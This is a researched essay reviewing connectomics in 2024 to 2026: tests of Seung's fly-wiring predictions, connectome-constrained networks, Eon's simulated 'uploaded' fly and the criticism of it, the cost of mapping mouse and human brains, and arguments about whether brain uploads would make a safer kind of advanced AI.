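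The most important assumption is that a Dm3 cell simply adds up its direct inputs. Seung also treats a synapse count as a measure of strength, which he admits is crude. He infers that Dm3 cells are inhibitory from the chemical they release and the genes their targets express, but he had no gene data for one of the three types. If excitatory signals that arrive through intermediate cells are enough to make a cell respond, its receptive field will be longer than he predicted. He decided against a full simulation because he would have had to guess too many of its settings.

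Recordings have since supported the main prediction. Currier and Clandinin (2025), in *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function*, measured the visual responses of 43 fly cell types and compared them with predictions from the wiring. The predictions were accurate for orientation but surprisingly poor for the size of receptive fields. According to Yongqi Li's blog summary of the paper (2025), Dm3 and TmY9 cells had the expected orientation preferences. A Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Connectomic Modeling of Orientation Selectivity in the Drosophila Optic Lobe* (2026), also describes a simulation of the circuit in which Dm3 responses closely resemble those that Heng Wu of the Clark Lab recorded in living flies.

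The poor results on size are less damaging to Seung than they sound. *Testing the power and limitations of predictive connectomics* (Currier, 2025), a conference abstract, reports that the spread of a cell's branches doesn't predict the size of its receptive field, and Seung had predicted this mismatch for Dm3. More awkwardly for him, it also reports that a sum of inputs weighted by their connections describes cells' responses poorly, because a few strong inputs have an outsized effect. Seung's predicted orientations could still be right, since the strongest inputs to a Dm3 cell lie along the line anyway. His finer predictions, about the length of the receptive field or what happens around it, are more doubtful. Currier also found that types with similar wiring don't reliably respond alike, which casts doubt on the preprint's practice of guessing a type's function from types with similar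 connections.

Two other studies offer weaker support for Seung's predictions. Liew, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome-Based Modelling Reveals Orientation Maps in the Drosophila Optic Lobe*, simulated the whole fly brain with spiking neurons and found orientation preferences in the Dm3 and TmY types that fit his predictions. But they used the same FlyWire connectome as Seung, so the agreement mainly shows that his conclusion holds when the rest of the circuit is simulated too. Nern and colleagues (2025), in *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system*, found the same three Dm3 types and their TmY partners in a second fly, which confirms the wiring but not the neurons' responses.

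Seung's prediction is good evidence that wiring can reveal what a type of cell does. It does little to test the connectome hypothesis, because he averaged over hundreds of cells to find a pattern that flies share, and the hypothesis is about what makes individuals differ.

### Copying the wiring

Explaining a circuit is different from using it to build AI. An engineer can borrow a principle from the brain, such as repeating one filter across an image, and ignore the rest, or copy the actual connections and hope that evolution has made them useful.

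*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen et al., 2024) describes the best-known network with copied wiring, which was meant to explain the fly's vision. The team built the network from the measured connections among 64 cell types in the fly's motion pathways, then trained it to detect motion, letting the training set the unknown properties of the neurons and synapses. The simulated neurons behaved like the real ones in 26 earlier studies. One reason may be that most pairs of fly neurons don't connect, which leaves fewer unknowns and fewer ways to do the task. The team tested this with artificial networks that recognize handwritten digits, and found that a wiring map constrains a network's activity more when its connections are sparse.

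A network can match a fly's neurons without performing well on engineering tasks, and if it does perform well, the exact wiring may not be the reason. Researchers check this with a rewired control, a network whose connections they have shuffled while keeping some simple statistics. Many controls preserve each neuron's degree, the number of connections it sends and receives. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026), a connectome's apparent advantage over random networks disappeared when it was compared with controls that preserved degree. This result held for five rewired networks, each tested three times.

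Other results look more favorable to the fly's wiring. In *What Survives on Real Drawings*, Kuklev (2026) used the trained motion network of Lappalainen and colleagues, without further training, to match the hatching on walls in architectural drawings to samples in each drawing's legend. Kuklev moved each patch of the drawing past the model eye, so that the hatching became a changing signal on 721 light receptors.

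| What did the matching | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.321 |
| Fly network, connections fully shuffled | 0.500 |
| Fly network, shuffled but keeping degrees | 0.539 |
| Fly network, shuffled but also keeping cell-type pairs and excitation or inhibition | 0.586 |
| Intact fly network | 0.857 |
| Signals from the receptors alone, with no fly network | 0.891 |
| Small convolutional network trained for the task | 0.959 |

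Rewiring clearly ruins this network, but that doesn't show that the fly's wiring is especially good. Kuklev doesn't describe retraining the rewired networks for this task, so they probably ran with settings tuned for different connections. Even the intact network did worse than the raw signals from its own model eye. On real construction drawings, a fly network beat a convolutional network with about 200 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but the convolutional network did better when Kuklev changed the source of the correct answers. Kuklev says the fly network performed more steadily because nobody had fitted it to any particular set of drawings, not because of its biological wiring.

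Training every network in the same way makes the comparison fairer. Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, trained the whole fly connectome and four kinds of rewired network this way. They fixed which neurons were connected and let training adjust only the strengths of the connections and the neurons' thresholds. The tasks were to tell blue circles from yellow ones, circles from stars, and larger groups of dots from smaller ones. Every network was nearly perfect on color. On shapes, the fly's wiring scored 64%, while networks whose connections had randomly chosen targets scored 70%.

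The random networks had many more long connections, which let signals reach the whole brain within two steps. When the team kept connection lengths the same as in the fly, the real wiring did slightly better than the shuffled versions. They conclude that the fly's wiring is efficient for its wiring cost, and write in their abstract that it wins "at matched wiring cost." That claim is too generous, because one of the random networks that beat the fly had exactly the same total length of wiring, divided into fewer and longer connections. The fly's wiring is the best of those tested if connections must be as short as a fly's, a limit that software doesn't have.

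Exact wiring may matter more for where signals go than for how well a network performs. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) describes a model of a fly larva's brain in which the number of connections each neuron has and the strengths of those connections are enough to set the overall response. The exact placement of synapses determines how signals from particular inputs travel through the brain. That placement would matter much more for simulating a larva than for building an image classifier.

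The measured advantage of a connectome over "random" wiring also depends on what researchers keep the same when they build the random control. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026) compares three methods of rewiring, using coarse maps of the links between brain regions. Between 40% and 79% of the apparent advantage of the adult maps came from the placement of connection strengths rather than from which regions were linked.

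Borrowing principles has produced more practical networks. Li, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision*, designed an image classifier with feedback loops and separate pathways like those that flies have for brightening and darkening, without reproducing the fly's individual connections. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of photograph, it got 66.25% right, against 69.25% for ResNet18, a convolutional network from 2015. It had a third as many parameters but needed four times as many arithmetic operations. On chest X-rays it was slightly more accurate than ResNet18. These results are respectable for a small network, but showing that the fly-inspired layout helped would require a comparison with an equally small network that has feedback loops but not that layout.

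### Does AI still need the brain?

The neuroscientists Anthony Zador and David Sussillo have both pointed out that transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, owe little to the brain. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017 for translating text. Its central operation, which lets each word in a passage draw on all the others, didn't come from a neural circuit. Transformers also compete with convolutional networks in vision, the field where the brain's influence was clearest. This is a strong argument against the idea that AI needs connectomes to advance, since its greatest recent successes came without them.

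One reply is that brains still do some things better. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than the computers that train and run large AI models. People and animals also keep learning all their lives, while an artificial network trained on something new tends to lose some of what it learned before. Both abilities are worth copying, but it is less clear that a wiring diagram would show how.

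So far, copying the fly hasn't saved much computation. In one of Kuklev's tests, which involved finding walls in drawings, a network built from a whole fly connectome took 7,622 seconds to train. A convolutional network with about the same number of parameters took 166 seconds and was far more accurate. Part of the brain's efficiency comes from its hardware, so copying its wiring in software on an ordinary chip doesn't reproduce all of that efficiency. The short connections that Correig-Fraga and colleagues studied might be more useful in neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons and where long wires consume energy.

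The optic lobe is a poor model for lifelong learning because its connections seem to depend so little on experience. Flies do learn smells in another region, the mushroom body, and Kuklev tried adding a layer inspired by it for the hatching task. The layer made no reliable difference, though the task didn't test whether a network can learn something new without forgetting. To copy that ability, an engineer would need to know the rules by which synapses change, but a map of one dead fly's brain shows only where its synapses were when it died.

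## Digital brains and the debate over uploads as a route to advanced AI, 2024 to 2026

A map of a dead fly's synapses is enough to start a simulation, and Seung has founded a company, Memazing, to build on such maps. The journalist Ashlee Vance announced the company in December 2025 in *Connectome Pioneer Sebastian Seung Is Building A Digital Brain* (2025). The published description of Vance's podcast interview with Seung, Core Memory's *The Next Step Toward Understanding The Nature Of Intelligence* (2025), begins "It's brain uploading time," but describes a narrower aim for Memazing. The company wants to build digital brains in software from maps of animal brains, work out how those brains function, and use the knowledge to create "a new form of computerized intelligence."

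Vance adds that this work could lead to more energy-efficient AI, help align AI with human intelligence, and be a major step toward emulating human brains and perhaps uploading minds. These are Vance's claims, not Seung's. In The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0*, Seung said that recent papers were starting "an entirely new field, which is connectome-based brain simulation." The benefit he described was that experimenters would waste less time on dead ends.

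Memazing appears to have released no model, data or paper by December 2026. Seung also seems to have written nothing about the risks of advanced AI, so the arguments about risk below are other people's. The best evidence on whether the company's plan could work comes from simulations that other groups have built on the FlyWire map.

### Running a fly's brain

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 of the fly's neurons using one of the simplest models of a spiking neuron, called leaky integrate-and-fire. It works like this:

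1. Each neuron has a voltage that rests at −52 millivolts and leaks back toward that value after any disturbance.
2. When a neuron spikes, each neuron it connects to gets a push 1.8 milliseconds later. The size of the push is 0.275 millivolts times the number of synapses between the two.
3. The push is upward if the first neuron is excitatory and downward if it is inhibitory. Software predicts which it is by identifying the cell's neurotransmitter from the electron microscope images.
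4. A neuron whose voltage reaches −45 millivolts spikes, resets, and can't spike again for 2.2 milliseconds.

If $v_i$ is the voltage of neuron $i$ and $g_i$ is the total push it is currently receiving, then

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt} = \frac{g_i - (v_i - V_{\text{rest}})}{T}, \qquad \frac{dg_i}{dt} = -\frac{g_i}{\tau},$$

where $T$ is 20 milliseconds and $\tau$ is 5. Each spike from neuron $j$ adds $\pm 0.275\, n_{ji}$ to $g_i$, where $n_{ji}$ is the number of synapses. These numbers imply that a resting neuron needs a simultaneous burst through about 160 excitatory synapses to make it spike, or fewer if bursts arrive in quick succession.

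The team tuned only the 0.275 value. The other settings came from earlier work on flies and are the same for every neuron. All the neurons stay silent until somebody stimulates a few of them.

The team mainly tested the model on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the proboscis's largest segment. When the researchers made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire at 100 spikes per second, MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, preserving only their overall distribution, MN9 fired in one run out of 100, so the model's success depends on which connections are strong.

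Shiu and colleagues report that 91% of the 164 predictions they could test agreed with experiments. This figure measures accuracy on those predictions, not how much of a fly's behavior the model reproduces. Most of the predictions came from one screen, in which the team used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies and checked whether the flies lifted their proboscis. The model was right about 10 of the 11 types it predicted would trigger the movement and 91 of the 95 it predicted would not, an overall accuracy of 95%. But only 14 types triggered the movement at all, so predicting "no" for every type would have been 87% accurate. Without this screen, the model's accuracy on the remaining predictions was 84%.

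A few individual predictions are more impressive than the percentages. Biologists had thought that one group of taste neurons, labeled Ir94e, attracted flies to mild salt. The model predicted that activating them would suppress feeding, and in living flies it did. Another prediction involved two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna that connect to a neuron involved in grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the grooming neuron, and recordings confirmed this, although the synapse counts alone suggest that both groups would activate it. The difference probably arises because the second group also excites cells that inhibit the grooming neuron.

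Some of the model's errors come from what it leaves out. Its neurons are silent by default, so an inhibitory neuron has no effect unless other neurons are already active. The model therefore missed a cell type called Phantom, which triggers feeding, perhaps by releasing other cells from inhibition. It also missed Usnea, whose effect seems to depend on neuropeptides, small proteins that often act as neuromodulators. The team found that disrupting neuropeptide production in Usnea had the same effect on feeding as silencing the cell. Kriegeskorte and Marder had warned about this sort of chemistry. The model also leaves out electrical synapses, which pass current directly between neurons and don't appear in the map.

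### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026, Michael Andregg, who runs the start-up Eon Systems, announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) that the company had connected this model to a simulated body. He wrote that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy" with only four ingredients: the connections, their strengths, the division into excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and the simple neuron model. But the 91% figure dates from 2024, when the model had no body, so it doesn't measure how the new fly behaves. The launch text, quoted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, gave 95%, which probably refers to the screen of 106 cell types.

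In Eon's video, a fly walks toward food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust collects on them, walks on, and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, explains how this works. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model, and the program reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body. One pair of cell types steers, for example, and another sets the walking speed. The body is an existing simulation called NeuroMechFly, with 87 joints.

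The connectome thus supplies the path from a taste or a touch to a command, but not the walking itself. For that, Eon used controllers that other software had already trained to imitate how flies walk, and chose by hand how strongly each command neuron should affect them. Eon used only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals from a real fly's brain to its body. The company added a separate model of the visual system, built by Lappalainen and colleagues, but described its activity as "somewhat decorative" because it barely affects what the simulated fly does. A version of the company's website, Eon Systems' *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence*, advertises "No hand-coded behaviors. No machine learning," which is hard to reconcile with these methods.

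Critics focused on how little the brain model has to do. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that the connectome could be replaced by a short script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. The video would look much the same. Eon did not simulate any of the roughly 15,000 nerve cord neurons that turn a command into leg movements in a real fly.

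The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes an experiment by Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington. The team attached a simulation of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly body, trained a network to translate between the two, and got the fly to walk. Worms have no legs, so their wiring can't contain instructions for walking. The experiment therefore shows that a walking virtual fly isn't evidence of a working fly brain. Eon's brain model may still do something useful, since its feeding and grooming circuits had passed separate tests in 2024. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, conceded that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

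Some of Eon's advisers were uncomfortable. Hayworth, the advocate of brain preservation, said he had privately urged the company not to claim an upload without "damn good evidence," according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* The economist Robin Hanson, another adviser, reposted the comment.

A better test would examine the model's internal activity. In *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, proposes checking whether the simulated neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly isn't doing a task. The foundation also asks whether an upload carries the memories of a particular individual, which is the question behind the connectome hypothesis. Simulations built on FlyWire can't be used to answer it, because nobody recorded what the mapped fly had learned before it died.

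Eon's fly can't learn either, as Andregg acknowledged. In the equations above, the synapse counts $n_{ji}$ never change. The effect of a spike fades within a fraction of a second, so once activity dies down, the model returns to its initial state. A living fly that gets a shock along with a smell will later avoid the smell, because synapses in its mushroom body have changed. The model would respond to the thousandth shock as it did to the first. To make it learn, researchers would have to add rules for how synapses change, which aren't in the map.

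Other data can help supply what a wiring map lacks. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a study of the elephantnose fish that combined a wiring map with other information to model how one part of the hindbrain learns to predict sensory signals. The result is promising but covers only a single circuit.

Better maps are also removing some of the reasons Eon could give for its shortcomings. Januszewski and Jain report that a map of a male fly's nervous system, including the nerve cord, was released in September 2026 with over 166,000 neurons. Hobbyists soon used it to make virtual flies that appeared to play video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could locate didn't run a full loop from the senses to movement. The creator of the best-known one admitted that it had been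 overtrained on a single song. Mineault still thinks the nerve cord could change what simulations can do, because it links the brain to the muscles.

### From fly to mouse to human

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, about 500 times as many as the fly in FlyWire. A human has about 86 billion, 1,200 times as many as a mouse and over 600,000 times as many as the fly.

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of mapping a complete mouse connectome. According to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the estimate was $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the computer's tracing errors. The work would take up to 17 years. Human proofreading would account for more than 95% of the cost, so reducing the number of errors would greatly lower the total.

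Schons now thinks the job could take about five years and cost $100 million, and credits three advances. Expansion microscopy swells brain tissue to 20 times its normal size, so researchers can trace neurons with light microscopes instead of electron microscopes. Protein "barcodes" from E11 Bio give neurons different colors, which makes them easier to tell apart. PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google, does much of the tracing and proofreading. Other experts are more cautious. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* gives an estimate of 10 to 15 more years for a mouse map.

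Eon's schedule is the most ambitious. The company plans to emulate a whole mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Its website says it scans one cubic millimeter a month and is speeding up. A mouse brain is roughly 500 cubic millimeters, so scanning alone would take more than 40 years at that rate.

At $100 million per mouse brain, a map costs about $1.40 per neuron. At that rate, a human map would cost around $120 billion, compared with at least $9 trillion at the 2023 estimate. The true cost would probably be higher, because a human brain has more than 2,000 times the volume of a mouse's. Januszewski and Jain, who work on these maps at Google, say that modeling a human brain remains out of reach.

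Running a brain simulation may be easier than collecting the data for it. Schons estimates that the simplest possible model of a mouse brain would need about 20 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, and a human one about 20,000. Chinese researchers have simulated 86 billion neurons at 1/120 of real speed, but they had to guess the wiring from a coarse brain scan. Above all, modelers lack recordings of living neurons, which they need to set the properties of the simulated ones. Even in the worm, nobody has recorded more than about half the neurons at once, and then only for a few minutes.

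### Would uploads be a safer kind of AI?

Some people who worry about advanced AI have hoped that uploads might arrive first. The idea depends on a feature of emulation that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom emphasized in their 2008 report *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*. Engineers copying a brain would need to understand its small parts, such as neurons and synapses, but not how those parts produce intelligence, so they could create a capable digital mind without knowing how to design one.

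Bostrom examined the safety case for uploads in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI far more capable than people. The argument is that an AI designed from scratch might have any goals, and its makers might not discover them until too late. An upload would start with human motives, and we have long experience of judging humans. Andregg makes the same case for Eon, writing that a good upload would be "aligned, with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions."

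Nearly all of the argument for uploads depends on the connectome hypothesis if the aim is to copy a particular trustworthy person. The scan must record whatever makes her more trustworthy than other people. If some of that is in molecules the scan misses, the upload might keep her intelligence but lose her restraint. A weaker version of the argument is that an upload would have the motives most people share, such as sympathy. Those motives could come from wiring and cell types that are much the same in everybody, so this version could hold even if the connectome hypothesis is false, though it would still require good models of the neurons.

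Current brain simulations are weakest at modeling motives. Eon lists hunger, arousal, mating state and neuromodulators among the things largely missing from its simulated fly, and these are the closest a fly comes to having motives. An emulation with good reflexes but badly modeled motives would be a poor candidate for a safe AI.

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) shows why even a perfect upload might not be safe. Hanson imagines an economy in which companies make enormous numbers of copies of the most productive uploads and run many of them far faster than human brains. An upload running 1,000 times faster than a person would live through almost three years in a day. Andregg mentions both speed and the ability to edit uploads as attractions, but an owner who could edit out an illness could also remove an upload's objections. Starting with human values therefore offers little protection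 without control over who holds the file. This problem barely depends on the connectome hypothesis, since an upload that remembered nothing of the original person's life could still be dangerous if it were intelligent and easy to copy.

Bostrom also warned that research aimed at uploads might first lead to neuromorphic AI, which scientists could build using principles from a brain they only partly understood. Such AI would have some of the brain's abilities without any particular person's values, and Bostrom suspected it might be especially unsafe. If uploads did come first, people would probably still build other kinds of advanced AI later, so humanity would face two dangerous transitions.

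The worry about neuromorphic AI depends on Seung's claim that scientists can read how a circuit works from its wiring, not on his connectome hypothesis. An engineer could use the filter that Seung predicted for the Dm3 cells, for example, without copying any individual fly. Memazing says it plans to work out how animal brains function and use the results for a new kind of machine intelligence, which is close to a definition of neuromorphic AI. On Bostrom's argument, then, Seung's program leans toward the outcome that advocates of safe uploads hoped to avoid. The program would also help those advocates, because any upload requires better models of each type of neuron.

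So far the danger looks small, because networks that borrow from the fly brain have had modest results. A discovery about how brains learn so much from so little experience would be more powerful and more worrying, but a static map of brain wiring is unlikely to reveal one.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, takes a more favorable view. In his 2023 essay *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, he argues that maps could help explain human social instincts, which he attributes to circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Designers might then be able to give an AI similar instincts. The argument does not depend on the connectome hypothesis, because it concerns circuits that people share. It is weakest on chemistry, because the hypothalamus relies heavily on neuropeptides, and Shiu's model went wrong on a neuron that seems to use them. Someone pursuing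 Byrnes's idea would want molecular data as well as the wiring.

### AI arrived first

Uploads now look very unlikely to arrive before advanced AI. The leading AI models of 2026 write most of their developers' code, and they were built without a connectome. Even on Schons's optimistic figures, a map of the mouse brain's wiring is about five years away, and a working human upload would take much longer.

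Schons began studying emulation mainly to reduce the risks of AI, because he thought that human thought and behavior might make AI models better aligned. He is now less certain of this because AI is developing so fast, and he puts more weight on what emulation could do for science and medicine. Andregg still links uploading to AI, but he now expects superintelligence to come first regardless, and sees uploading as the way people will keep up with it. Uploads would then have to follow soon afterward, which they might if AI did much of the work.

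AI already does some of the work of mapping brains, and PATHFINDER is partly responsible for the fall in the estimated price of a mouse brain map. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect further progress in mapping and simulating brains to depend substantially on AI. If the trend continues, human uploads are more likely to be a product of advanced AI than a route to it, and would then come too late to supply the first advanced AI with human values. The neuromorphic risk would also shrink, because a principle learned from a fly or mouse brain adds less danger if very capable AI already exists. Byrnes's proposal could still be useful, since an explanation of social instincts might help with any AI that people haven't yet built, but only if the mapping and experiments move quickly enough.
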